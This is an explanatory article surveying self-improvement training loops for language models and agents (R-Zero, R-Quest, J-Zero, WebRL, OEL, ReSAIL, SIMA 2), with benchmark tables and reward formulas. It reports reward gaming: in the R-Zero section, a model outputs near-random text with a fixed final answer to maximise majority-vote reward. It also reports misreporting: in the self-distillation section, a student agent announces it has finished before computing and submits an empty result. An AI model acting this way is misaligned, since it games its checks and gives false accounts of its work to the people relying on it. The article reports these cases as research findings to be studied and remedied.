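*SWE-Growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, November 2026) addresses bugs that the solver never fixes. A 30B model first made four attempts at each of 63 planted bugs. It failed every attempt on 47 and succeeded every time on three. Under GRPO, these 50 bugs, 79.4% of the total, would have provided no learning signal. A 35B teacher model, which does not train during the loop, fixed 17 of the 47 at least once in four attempts.

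In each round, the proposer plants bugs, and the solver and teacher try to repair them. If the solver fails all four attempts and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the teacher's successful repairs become examples for fine-tuning the solver. The fine-tuned solver then tries the selected bugs again. GRPO trains it on the bugs that it now repairs in some attempts but not all, and less often than the teacher does. The proposer earns a reward when its bug qualifies for either kind of training.

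The comparison included SSR alone and SSR with examples from the same teacher. Round 0 is warm-up training on repairs by Kimi-K3, a stronger model. Each cell gives the SWE-Bench Pro score, then the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks that none of the methods trained on.

| Round | SSR | SSR with teacher | SWE-Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.7% / 11.0% | 27.7% / 11.0% | 27.7% / 11.0% |
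| 0 | 28.2% / 11.8% | 28.4% / 13.1% | 28.5% / 13.8% |
| 1 | 28.6% / 12.7% | 29.2% / 14.0% | 30.2% / 16.0% |
| 2 | 29.1% / 13.1% | 29.9% / 14.7% | 31.7% / 17.2% |

SSR gained 1.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro in these experiments, which were much smaller than the one in which Wei and colleagues reported a gain of 7.8. In one round, SWE-Growth's fine-tuning used 36 examples and its GRPO stage made nine updates. Its attempts across all rounds totaled about 98 million tokens, whereas the original SSR run trained on roughly 2.5 billion. The scores are averages of three evaluations, not of three training runs.

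The teacher scored 38.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, so the solver could simply have been catching up with it. Liang and colleagues point out that after one round, the solver fixed 20 problems that neither the teacher nor the untrained solver had fixed, out of 688 that all three attempted. Some of these fixes may be luck, since in a larger comparison of the solver before and after that round, it newly solved 65 problems but failed 44 that it had previously solved.

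A test with a weaker teacher is more persuasive. The teacher, a 9B model, solved 192 of the 688 problems. The solver solved 195 before training and 208 after training with this teacher. A teacher that is no better overall can still help by solving some of the problems the solver misses.

SWE-Growth relies on more outside help than SSR. It started with 101 resolved issues from 92 repositories, along with the developers' fixes and tests, and used two other models to provide examples. A separate set of development problems determined when to stop training. With 101 starting issues, the score on SWE-Bench Pro levelled off at 32.0%, 0.3 points above its round 2 score. The plateau rose to 32.6% with 400 starting issues and 33.3% with 1,000. On Terminal-Bench, however, the run with 1,000 issues scored 16.1%, lower than the 17.5% for the run with 101.

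## R-Zero: self-written questions marked by majority vote

R-Zero has no outside checker, whereas self-play on software still relies on tests that people wrote. One copy of a language model writes mathematics questions, another copy answers each question ten times, and the most common answer counts as correct. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that this method improved the model for one to three rounds and then began to make it worse. Later experiments traced part of the damage to the questions. Two successors, R-Quest and J-Zero, kept their gains for ten rounds, but both needed help from an outside model.

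### One round of R-Zero

The proposer and solver start from the same base model and train separately. A round goes as follows:

1. The proposer writes competition-style questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. GRPO trains the proposer for five steps, rewarding questions that divide the solver's answers.
2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 new questions. The solver again gives ten answers to each, and the most common answer becomes the label.
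3. The gate keeps a question if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
4. GRPO trains the solver for 15 steps on these questions. An answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

The proposer's reward is

1 − 2 × |a − ½| − repetition penalty

where a is the share of answers that match the most common one. Without the penalty, a question earns 1 if five of ten answers agree, 0.6 if three or seven agree, and 0 if all ten do. The penalty depends on wording. Software groups questions that share many phrases, and each question loses an amount equal to its group's share of the batch. The total reward can't fall below zero.

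R-Zero bases the proposer's reward only on how often the solver's answers to the same question agree, whereas Absolute Zero bases it on how often they are correct.

### Six answers with the same mistake

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 20, but the solver answers 24 six times and 20 four times. Agreement is 0.6, so the proposer earns 0.8 before any penalty. The gate keeps the question, and 24 becomes the label.

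During training, the solver makes five new attempts and, at the same odds, answers 24 three times and 20 twice. The average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. GRPO therefore gives each wrong answer (24) an advantage of +0.82 and each correct answer (20) an advantage of −1.22, which makes the solver less likely to answer 20.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if a model keeps training on a single question with this kind of reward, the probability of its most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct. But models train on many questions at once. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that at ordinary batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a question came from that question's own label, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch.

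Correct labels tend to push the weights in a common direction, while wrong labels on unrelated questions push them in different directions and largely cancel out. In one batch, the most common answer was wrong on 76 questions. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of those questions.

Errors in the rewards stop cancelling out when they have something in common. In another test, the researchers reversed about 20% of a set of correct rewards. When they chose which ones to reverse at random, the average update still pointed in the right direction. When they chose by answer length, the cosine between the average update and the correct one fell to 0.29. When they reversed 31% this way, the update pointed slightly in the wrong direction.

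True labels also worked better in full training runs. After 20 steps, the accuracy of the model's most common answer on a standard mathematics test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels and to 84.5% with true labels.

### Collapse on human-written problems

Majority-vote training can fail even when people write the problems. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) gave a 7B model human-written problems without the answers. At each step, the model made 32 attempts at each of 16 problems and earned a reward for each attempt that matched the most common answer. On two sets of problems, its best scores on new problems were about as good as those of a model trained with true answers. On a harder set of 17,398 problems, it improved about as fast at first, but its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

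The training reward jumped as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which earned it the maximum reward. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a model reasoned correctly through a problem but gave 0 as its final answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that rewards for agreement or confidence eventually failed in every model tested except one specialised in mathematics, which stayed stable with majority voting but collapsed when rewarded for confidence.

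Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. Another was to take every label from the original model, so that the labels could not change as the solver trained. The last was to train only on the easiest third of the problems.

R-Zero only partly applies the second remedy. Its labels stay fixed for 15 steps, but each round takes new ones from the latest solver. It does the opposite of the third remedy, since its proposer gets a higher reward for questions on which the solver's answers disagree.

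### Three good rounds at most

Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero for four rounds on three sizes of Qwen model. The table gives the average score on mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and all three models were still well above their starting scores after the fourth. Larger models peaked later. Some of the changes between rounds are small enough to be noise, but the 4B model's 2.6-point drop in round four is less likely to be noise.

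The labels also became less accurate. With Google's Gemini model supplying the reference answers, the share of correct labels for the 4B model fell from 71.0% in round one to 42.2% in round four. But label accuracy did not predict when a model would decline. The 0.6B model peaked in round one, when 70.6% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving in round three, when 48.8% were correct. Huang and colleagues concluded that wrong labels were not the only cause of the decline and suggested that training on its own output had also made the model less varied or amplified its biases.

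Using one set of weights for both roles made the problem worse. The combined model peaked in round one and produced less accurate labels in every round. The researchers suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

### Broken questions and repeated questions

In *Questioning the Questions* (October 2026), Li, Huang and colleagues, a team that included two of R-Zero's developers, ran R-Zero again on the 4B model. They had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, judge 200 of the proposer's questions from each round. The share it judged valid fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Invalid questions had contradictory conditions, missing information, more than one reasonable reading or no solution.

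The gate lowered the proportion of valid questions, to 27.64% of those it kept in round five, although Huang and colleagues had expected it to improve quality because a bad question should produce scattered answers. A bad question can also split the answers evenly between two values. For example, if a rectangle's sides are in the ratio 2:1 and one side is 4, its area could be 8 or 32. If the solver gives each answer half the time, the question passes the gate and earns the proposer the maximum reward. The gate also removes clear questions that the solver answers consistently.

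Li and colleagues tested whether these questions did harm. They trained the 4B model on two sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in the original set, and GPT-5.6-Sol repaired them for the second set, changing their difficulty as little as possible. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the model averaged 49.91 after training on the repaired set and 46.54 after training on the original set. The untrained model scored 46.17, so the original set raised its average by only 0.37 points. The stronger model may also have improved the questions in other ways, but the result is good evidence that invalid questions contribute to the decline.

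The proposer also repeated itself. In a sample of 200 questions that passed the gate in round five, three types made up 59.5%. Questions of the same type had the same mathematical set-up and asked for the same thing, with different numbers or wording. R-Zero's penalty missed much of this repetition because it compares phrases, and it split the largest type into 22 groups. If a type fills 22% of a batch, each question loses 0.22 when the software counts the type as one group, but only 0.01 when it splits the type into 22 equal groups.

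Repetition could also make wrong labels more harmful. A solver that misunderstands one question will probably make the same mistake on its variants, and these errors would push the weights in the same direction instead of cancelling out. Neither Wilson and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested this directly.

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, tackles the narrowing with a map of mathematics. Software sorted about 12,500 human-written problems into 128 regions by meaning, and it counts how often the proposer visits each one. The proposer's reward for a question of suitable difficulty is multiplied by

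1 + 5 × exp(−visits to the region / average visits per region)

This comes to 6 for an unvisited region and about 2.8 for one with an average number of visits. The counts carry over between rounds, while R-Zero's penalty depends only on the current batch. The method beat R-Zero by about four points on each of two benchmarks, but it needs the human-written problems to define the map.

### How R-Quest screens its questions

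Li and colleagues' remedy, R-Quest, adds two tests to R-Zero. The first checks whether a question is valid. Before the loop begins, the solver trains on a labelled set of R-Zero's questions, learning to answer the valid ones and write INVALID for the rest. It loses half a point for rejecting a valid question, which discourages it from rejecting everything.

The solver responds to each new question nine times. If at least five responses are INVALID, the question fails and the proposer receives a negative reward. The solver then answers each remaining question ten more times. Much as in R-Zero, the most common answer becomes the label, and the loop keeps only questions where agreement among the answers is neither very high nor very low.

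The second test is for novelty. A frozen copy of the base model compares each question with eight others from the same batch, picked at random. The question earns no reward if any of them is of the same type. If p is the share of the other questions that are of that type, the chance of passing is approximately

(1 − p)⁸

The table gives this chance for eight comparisons and for the stricter version with 16.

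| Share of the batch of the same type | Passes eight comparisons | Passes 16 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 44% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.3% |

Common types of question therefore bring too little reward to be worth repeating, and nobody has to list the types in advance. With 16 comparisons, the questions were more varied but the solver did worse in mathematics. Li and colleagues suggest that the stricter test also removed harder versions of familiar questions, which would have been useful practice.

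### Ten rounds of R-Zero and R-Quest

Both methods started from a 4B model that scored 46.17. R-Zero peaked at 49.10 in round three and fell to 34.60 by round ten, 11.57 points below the untrained model. R-Quest reached 51.92 in round ten, 5.75 points above the untrained model, and scored higher than R-Zero's peak in every round.

R-Quest avoided a collapse and mostly held its gains over the second half of the run. Its best score in the first five rounds was 51.64, and the next five raised that by only 0.28 points, so there is little sign that it would keep improving.

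The validity test did the most to keep the loop stable. The model collapsed late in the run without it, while removing the novelty test caused a gentler decline in performance, which stayed above the starting score. The validity test also worked better when the solver kept learning to recognise bad questions than when a frozen model did the screening.

By round ten, the solver caught 86% of the invalid questions in a held-out set. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was 72.93%, so it accepted only about 60% of the valid ones. A gate for self-written questions can apparently work even if it rejects many good ones, because the proposer can always write more.

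The labels in R-Quest remained poor. In round ten, the solver's most common answer was correct on 54.69% of the valid questions sampled. The corresponding figure for R-Zero, on its own proposer's questions, was 2.06%, even though its solver retained some mathematical ability and still averaged 34.60 on the benchmarks. Invalid questions don't fully explain R-Zero's low figure, since 49.0% of its questions were valid in round ten, up from 39.5% in round five.

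R-Quest depends on outside help that R-Zero does not have. GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger model, labelled the solver's initial training data by sorting the questions into valid and invalid and answering the valid ones. People checked some of the doubtful cases. The training portion contained 1,943 questions, and examples from it, with their labels, made up 10% of the solver's data in every later round. The loop made no further calls to GPT-5.6-Sol.

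The initial training alone raised the score by only 0.9 points, to 47.07. However, the repeated examples also kept giving the solver checked answers, so the validity test may not fully explain the later stability. GPT-5.6-Sol also judged the validity of the questions in the final comparison, which favours a method that learned from GPT-5.6-Sol's labels.

### J-Zero: training the judge too

Majority voting works only when answers can match exactly. Two good resignation letters will be worded differently, so counting identical answers can't show which is better. *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids voting by having the proposer write a hint with each question. The proposer gets a higher reward when the hint lowers the probability the solver assigns to its original answer, and the solver is trained to prefer the answer it gives with the hint. This needs no judge, but it assumes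 that hints usually improve the answers.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026) trains a judge along with the proposer and solver. The judge is a separate 8B model that scores each answer from 0 to 1. The solver's reward is the judge's score, and the proposer's reward is higher when the solver's average score is low. Software selects the proposer's tasks on which the solver's scores vary most.

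If the judge trained on its own verdicts, it could reinforce its own mistakes. Its training data therefore consists of pairs of answers in which the way they were produced determines which one counts as better. There are two sources:

- The solver and the proposer both answer the same task, and the solver's answer counts as better. The solver has trained to answer tasks, while the proposer has trained only to write them.
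- The proposer splits a task into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

For each pair, training minimises

loss = −log σ(score of the better answer − score of the worse answer)

where the scores are the judge's raw outputs, before conversion to the 0–1 scale, and σ turns their difference into a probability. If the judge prefers the right answer by one point, the loss is 0.31. If it prefers the wrong one by a point, the loss is 1.31, so the update corrects it more strongly.

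Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. The solver's answer beat the proposer's in 87.9% of pairs at first, and in about 66% later. The combined answers won only 21.1% of comparisons with single attempts in the first round, but more than half from the fourth round onwards and eventually 70% to 80%.

The judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds, so only about 55% of its first-round pairs were correct. These early mistakes seem to have mattered little, since a version with a frozen judge did about as well for three rounds before levelling off.

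The table gives results for the 4B model. The first column of scores averages tests with checkable answers, and the second averages open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

| Method | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

R-Zero and G-Zero peaked in the second round, while J-Zero improved in every round up to the tenth. The frozen-judge version shared the rest of J-Zero's method, so comparing the two gives good evidence that training the judge helped J-Zero keep improving. The judge also got better on an independent test, especially at picking a plain but correct answer over a more polished but worse one.

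Ten rounds go past R-Zero's early peak, but they cannot show that the loop would continue indefinitely. They contain 150 solver updates, while Shafayat and colleagues' model completed 400 to 600 before it collapsed. The researchers also stopped each method when its average on either group of benchmarks began to fall and reported the checkpoint before the fall, so the published scores leave out any later decline.

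Other language models graded the open-ended tasks, so some of that improvement could reflect preferences the trained models share with the graders. A 3B Llama model also gained much less, with increases of 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

J-Zero's judge started as a reward model already trained to compare answers, even though the paper's full title includes "from Zero Data". Chu and colleagues suggest that future work start all three roles from one base model, which would test whether the loop can develop its own useful judge.

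## Agents that learn from their own deployments in text worlds and on websites

An agent on a website gets feedback that R-Zero's solver never had. If it clicks the wrong link, the wrong page loads. But web pages rarely show whether the agent has finished the task, so the loop still needs a way to learn from its attempts. In 2024, WebRL trained a separate model to judge success. Newer methods can work without a judge. The agent writes notes on its attempts, then trains to act as it would with the notes even when they are removed. These methods can improve an agent quickly, but in tests over three rounds they often left it worse than when it started.

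### WebRL: turning failures into new tasks

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WebRL*, trained open models on copies of five websites, including a forum, a map and an online shop. The agent reads a page's code and replies with one action, such as clicking a button or typing in a box. Training on human demonstrations first raised the 8B version of Llama 3.1 from 4.8% to 20.6% on WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks that people had checked. The agent then went through eight rounds:

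1. GPT-4o, a stronger model, writes new tasks based on ones that the agent has failed. A gate removes tasks that the websites can't support, and 500 remain.
2. The agent attempts the new tasks.
3. A judge, also an 8B model, reads the task, the agent's actions and the final page, and answers yes or no.
4. The agent trains on these attempts and on some of its past successes.

Some new tasks are clearer or easier versions of the failed ones, and others are harder. In one early task, the agent had to find the purchase dates of the eight largest pending orders in a certain period. In a later one, it had to compare the largest pending orders with the largest completed ones.

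The judge was right about 79.4% of 100 attempts that people had labelled. If the agent succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, and the judge is right about 80% of both the successes and the failures, the judge will accept 24 successes and 14 failures, so 37% of the attempts it accepts will be failures. The agent improved anyway, perhaps because unrelated errors partly cancel out, as Wilson and colleagues found with majority-vote labels.

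After eight rounds, the 8B agent completed 42.4% of the test tasks. DigiRL, an earlier method that practised on a fixed set of tasks for eight rounds, reached 30.3%. WebRL's average success rate rose overall in four repetitions, but its success rate on the map site rose at first and then fell. Qi and colleagues suspect this decline was a trade-off for better performance on other sites.

The update rule limits how far each round can change the agent. For each action, training minimises

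(β × log(new probability / reference probability) − A)²

where the reference probability comes from a frozen copy of the agent and A estimates how much the action helped or hurt the attempt. If β is 1, an action with an A of 0.5 should become about 1.65 times as likely. A larger β makes the change smaller.

Practice on past successes was just as important. Without it, performance got worse over successive rounds, and with both the practice and the limit on changes removed, the agent stayed below its starting score. After one round, the agent scored 31.5% when it reviewed only moderately familiar successes, 27.9% with the most familiar and 23.0% with the least familiar. Adding past failures slowed progress, because the update also discouraged the correct steps in them.

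Later web agents have kept much of this design, including its dependence on stronger models. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) describes an agent that chooses its next tasks from a pool of 1,573 that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in advance, based on their similarity to tasks it has failed. The agent in *OpenWebRL* (2026) instead practices on live websites, after initial training on a stronger model's trajectories.

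### Learning to act without the notes

WebRL's judge was trained on 12,200 examples that software had labelled using success tests for each task. A company whose agent works on its customers' computers usually has no such tests and can't use those computers for practice. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed a loop for this situation. The loop needs only a record of what the agent did and the text it received in reply.

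A round of Online Experiential Learning (OEL) goes as follows:

1. The agent attempts tasks, and software records the trajectories.
2. The same model reads some of the trajectories and writes notes on what they suggest, such as the likely rules of a game.
3. Software makes a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, and puts the notes in its prompt. The student starts with the same weights but doesn't see the notes.
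4. At points taken from other recorded trajectories, the student writes its next response. Training moves its probabilities towards the ones that the teacher gives for the same response.
5. The trained student becomes the agent for the next round.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the probabilities of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, both are versions of the same model, but the teacher is also given privileged information, which is anything available during training but not when the student later acts. In OEL, the notes are the privileged information.

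At each token of the student's response, the loss is

sum over possible next tokens of p × log(p / q)

where p is the student's probability without the notes and q is the teacher's probability with them. Suppose the student is equally likely to move up or right, while the teacher's notes about holes lead it to give 10% to up and 90% to right. The loss is 0.51. If the student moves to 20% and 80%, the loss falls to 0.04. The student gets this correction at every token, not just one score at the end of a task. The training step comes from an earlier paper, *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026).

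Dong and colleagues tested OEL on two small puzzles without giving the models the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a 3×3 grid with two holes, and in Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. A 1.7B model solved 7.3% of Frozen Lake puzzles before training and 23.8% with its notes in the prompt. After one round of training, it solved 31.1% without the notes. The trained model may have done better than the model with notes because it trained on game positions that the notes had not drawn on. Notes from a 4B model helped less, and the final score was 22.7%. Success rates kept rising in later rounds, and by the third, the 1.7B model's responses were about 30% shorter.

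Nothing checks whether the notes are correct. The paper's sample notes on Sokoban describe the box as an obstacle and advise the player to walk to the target, although the aim is to push the box there. Notes still raised success on Sokoban, on average, from 7.5% to 18.2% when placed in the prompt and to 21.4% after training. But training can turn a mistaken note into a habit, and deleting the note doesn't undo that.

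### Three rounds in a simulated house

Jin, Xu and colleagues reported in *ReSAIL* (September 2026) that OEL could collapse on longer tasks. They used ALFWorld, a house described in text, and TextCraft, a text version of Minecraft's crafting. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), Shalev, Ding and Jamnik list six types of ALFWorld task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere.

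Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters went through three rounds of 30 updates. Each round used 960 new trajectories for household tasks and 240 for crafting. In this version of OEL, each note summarised a single trajectory, and the teacher used it only at steps from that trajectory. Notes on successes contained a short plan and the most important actions, while notes on failures contained a diagnosis and a corrected plan.

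ReSAIL adds two remedies to OEL. The table gives success rates without notes, and the household tasks are ones unlike those in training.

| Model and tasks | Untrained | OEL, rounds 1–3 | OEL with ReSAIL, rounds 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, household | 39.6% | 47.1, 46.1, 38.5% | 57.3, 63.5, 67.2% |
| 8B, household | 57.0% | 66.7, 61.7, 41.4% | 70.8, 73.4, 78.4% |
| 4B, crafting | 61.3% | 62.0, 54.7, 43.7% | 63.3, 64.0, 64.0% |
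| 8B, crafting | 64.0% | 63.0, 61.3, 51.3% | 69.0, 72.3, 73.7% |

In all four cases, plain OEL ended below the untrained model, though only by about a point for the 4B model on household tasks. On familiar kinds of household task, OEL also declined in the third round but stayed above the starting score. On unfamiliar household tasks with the 8B model, SDPO, another self-distillation method, ended at 49.2% alone and 75.3% with ReSAIL. Fine-tuning the same model on its successes gave smaller early gains on those tasks but no collapse, and it ended at 63.8%.

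The paper's error margins come from testing the same trained models three times, so they do not measure how much results would vary between training runs. But luck is an unlikely explanation for ReSAIL's lead, because it did better with both methods, both model sizes and every group of text tasks.

It is much less certain how long the improvement would last. Three rounds contain only 90 updates, and Lin's reinforcement-learning run improved for about 50 steps before it collapsed. The 4B model had also stopped improving at crafting by the third round. Both models are small, and the simulated tasks have clear goals and no real users.

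### How a student becomes a worse teacher

Each student in the loop later becomes a teacher. OEL trains it only to act without notes, but a teacher has to use notes well. Both abilities depend on the same weights, so this training can make the model worse at using notes. Jin and colleagues propose that the next student then gets a worse teacher, and that the damage builds up from round to round.

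In a test of this, the untrained 4B model attempted 128 unfamiliar household tasks and wrote a note on each attempt. Every later version then tried the same tasks with and without those notes, so any change came from the model and not from the quality of the notes. The table compares full ReSAIL training with the same training without retention, the part meant to preserve a model's ability to use notes.

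| Round | No retention: without notes | No retention: with notes | Retention: without notes | Retention: with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.6% | 49.2% | 39.6% | 49.2% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 61.5% | 57.3% | 58.9% |
| 2 | 58.9% | 52.6% | 63.5% | 69.8% |
| 3 | 45.6% | 44.8% | 67.2% | 70.3% |

The notes initially raised success by 9.6 points, but without retention, by round 2 they lowered it by 6.3. The timing supports the proposed cause, because between rounds 1 and 2 success with notes fell by 8.9 points and success without them by only 1.5. Success without notes fell more sharply a round later, after the weakened model had served as a teacher.

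Jin and colleagues also tried a form of retention that preserved how the model behaves without notes. It reached 65.9% success in round 3, almost as high as the 67.2% with ReSAIL's retention, even though adding notes lowered its success to 62.2%. Most of the benefit over three rounds may therefore have come from limiting how much the model changed. Preserving its ability to use notes could matter more in a longer run, but nobody has tested that.

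The teacher's extra information can also cause errors within a single round. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the most frequent artist in a user's music recommendations. The teacher had an instruction naming the right data source and solved the task in two steps. The trained student also took two steps, but it looked in the user's playlists, announced that it had finished before computing anything, and submitted an empty variable. It had learned to act as confidently as the teacher without the teacher's information. More training can't fix this, because the right action depends on an instruction the student never sees.

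The same thing could happen in ALFWorld if a note gives the location of a mug. The teacher would go straight to the right cabinet, and the student would learn to go straight to a cabinet without the information needed to choose the right one. Notes on the general rules of a game, like those in Dong and colleagues' experiments, are less likely to cause this problem.

When the student fails most attempts at a task, Su and colleagues put the instruction in its own prompt, let it try again, and train on the results with GRPO. This raised average scores by 7% to 58% relative to plain GRPO, but it requires a way to repeat the task and check the result. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) compared ten self-distillation methods with GRPO on four sets of agent tasks and found that none beat GRPO in every setting. Some runs with strong final scores had been unstable during training.

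### What each remedy contributes

ReSAIL's first remedy is to train only on the steps where the notes most affect the teacher's predictions. At each recorded step, software compares the teacher's probabilities with and without the note. On household tasks, it keeps the 5% of steps where they differ most, or 30 steps from a batch of 600. It also gives equal weight to each trajectory that has selected steps, so that a trajectory with many selected steps can't dominate the update.

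The second remedy, retention, adds a penalty when the student's behaviour with notes moves away from the teacher's. The full loss is

imitation loss on the selected steps + 0.5 × retention loss on all steps

The retention loss uses the same formula as the imitation loss, except that both models see the notes. Jin and colleagues tested the parts separately with the 4B model on unfamiliar household tasks.

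| Added to OEL | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.1% | 46.1% | 38.5% |
| Selection | 61.5% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Equal weight for trajectories | 51.3% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Selection and equal weight | 60.4% | 58.9% | 45.6% |
| Retention | 49.0% | 49.7% | 53.9% |
| All three | 57.3% | 63.5% | 67.2% |

Selection produced the largest early gain but did nothing to prevent the later collapse. Adding retention to the other two parts slightly lowered the first-round score but allowed steady improvement in later rounds, so a developer who tested only one round would have left retention out.

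The early gain depends on which steps the software chooses. With the rest of ReSAIL unchanged, the model scored 57.3% after one round using the top 5% of steps, 45.8% using a random 5%, and 40.4% using the 5% where the notes mattered least. Doubling the weight on retention from 0.5 to 1 lowered the third-round score from 67.2% to 63.3%, presumably because the student could no longer change enough. First-round training took about 23% more computing time with the full method than with OEL.

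### Letting the teacher do the task

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had already found a similar decline in agents that answer questions by searching the web (*Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*). The decline was partly due to the notes used for training. Of the notes on individual attempts, 93.9% contained details specific to a question, and training on these notes helped for one round before performance fell below the untrained model's. Training on notes about general strategies helped for longer but did not always prevent a decline.

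In OEL, the student acts and the teacher comments on each step, even when the student is already far off course. Chen and colleagues' main remedy is to have the teacher carry out the whole task using its notes, then train the student only on the successful attempts. The student then sees how the steps of a good attempt fit together from beginning to end.

They also varied whether the teacher received all its notes at the start or only the relevant ones at each step. The table gives the 4B model's accuracy on WebWalkerQA, a set of questions that require searching websites. The untrained model scored 16.6%.

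| Who acts | Notes | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | All at the start | 29.0% | 22.5% | 19.9% |
| Student | Relevant ones at each step | 35.0% | 32.4% | 31.5% |
| Teacher | All at the start | 25.9% | 31.0% | 12.8% |
| Teacher | Relevant ones at each step | 30.6% | 30.7% | 33.1% |

Letting the teacher act didn't prevent a collapse when the teacher had all the notes from the start. In the third round, models trained this way answered without searching in 63.8% of cases, whereas those trained with step-by-step notes never did. Chen and colleagues suggest that advice about when to finish had reached the teacher too early. With step-by-step notes, letting the teacher act helped a little on WebWalkerQA and more on GAIA, a more general test, where third-round accuracy was 33.3% with the teacher acting and 25.6% without.

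DeepSeek-V4, a much stronger model, wrote and selected these notes, which helped but wasn't essential. When the 4B model did both jobs itself, it still kept its gains with the teacher acting, scoring 29.0%, 28.5% and 30.0% on WebWalkerQA.

Dong and colleagues had found nearly the opposite on Frozen Lake, where training on the student's own responses gave better results than training on the teacher's and did less damage to the model's ability to follow unrelated instructions. But their teacher wrote single responses, and they did not remove the unsuccessful ones. Jin and colleagues tested a similar method, in which the teacher wrote a response at each step of an old trajectory and the student copied it. On unfamiliar household tasks, the 4B model fell from 43.2% in the first round to 18.2% in the third. Teacher-written responses are therefore not enough by themselves. The benefit in Chen and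 colleagues' experiments probably came from using complete attempts, removing failures, or both.

Both require access that OEL was designed to do without. The teacher has to return to the environment to make new attempts, and something has to determine which ones succeeded. Searching the web again is easy, and the training questions came with known answers. A customer's order or private files may have changed or become unavailable. In that case, only methods that work from existing records, such as ReSAIL, can be used.

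## Game and robot agents that practise unattended

A game can restart as often as training requires, whereas an agent that has finished a customer's order usually can't go back and try again. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 learned new skills without new human demonstrations by practising in games and computer-generated worlds that were new to it. One Gemini model chose its tasks and another scored its attempts. Robots are harder to train unattended, because something has to put the objects back after each attempt, and cameras don't always show whether the attempt succeeded. Two robot systems from 2025 improved through practice, but both had people nearby to reset the scene.

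### How SIMA 2 practises

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small Google model, that plays 3D games. It acts through key presses and mouse movements and sees only the video frames a human player would see, whereas ALFWorld describes its rooms in text. SIMA 2 can't read the game's internal data to check whether it has, for example, picked up a stick.

The agent had a lot of human help before it practised alone. According to *SIMA 2* (2025), most of the agent's training data came from people playing games, sometimes with one person giving live instructions and another carrying them out. The agent was then trained with reinforcement learning, mainly on tasks that contractors had suggested, and software checked whether it succeeded. Without any of this training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the test tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

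The self-improvement loop then runs in a new game:

1. A Gemini model, the proposer, looks at the scene and writes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out from there.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100. Its rubric rewards completing the task and penalises unnecessary actions, and a score of 50 counts as success.
4. Software stores the attempt with its score, and the stored experience trains the next version of the agent.

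The proposer can also identify which skills the agent is weak at. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, SIMA 2 struggled at first with the crafting menu, which is unlike those in the training games. The proposer set more tasks involving the menu until the agent learned to use it.

WebRL trained its judge on thousands of labelled examples, whereas SIMA 2's scorer works from a written prompt. The researchers adjusted the prompt until the scores matched a small dataset of people's preferences between pairs of attempts. They don't report how often the final version agreed with people.

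### Gains in ASKA and Genie 3

The researchers had kept ASKA, a game released in 2024, out of SIMA 2's training. Their first experiment used a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, putting out a campfire and opening a workshop menu. The original agent scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Later versions did so on every task, and their average score passed that of people who had played ASKA for several hours.

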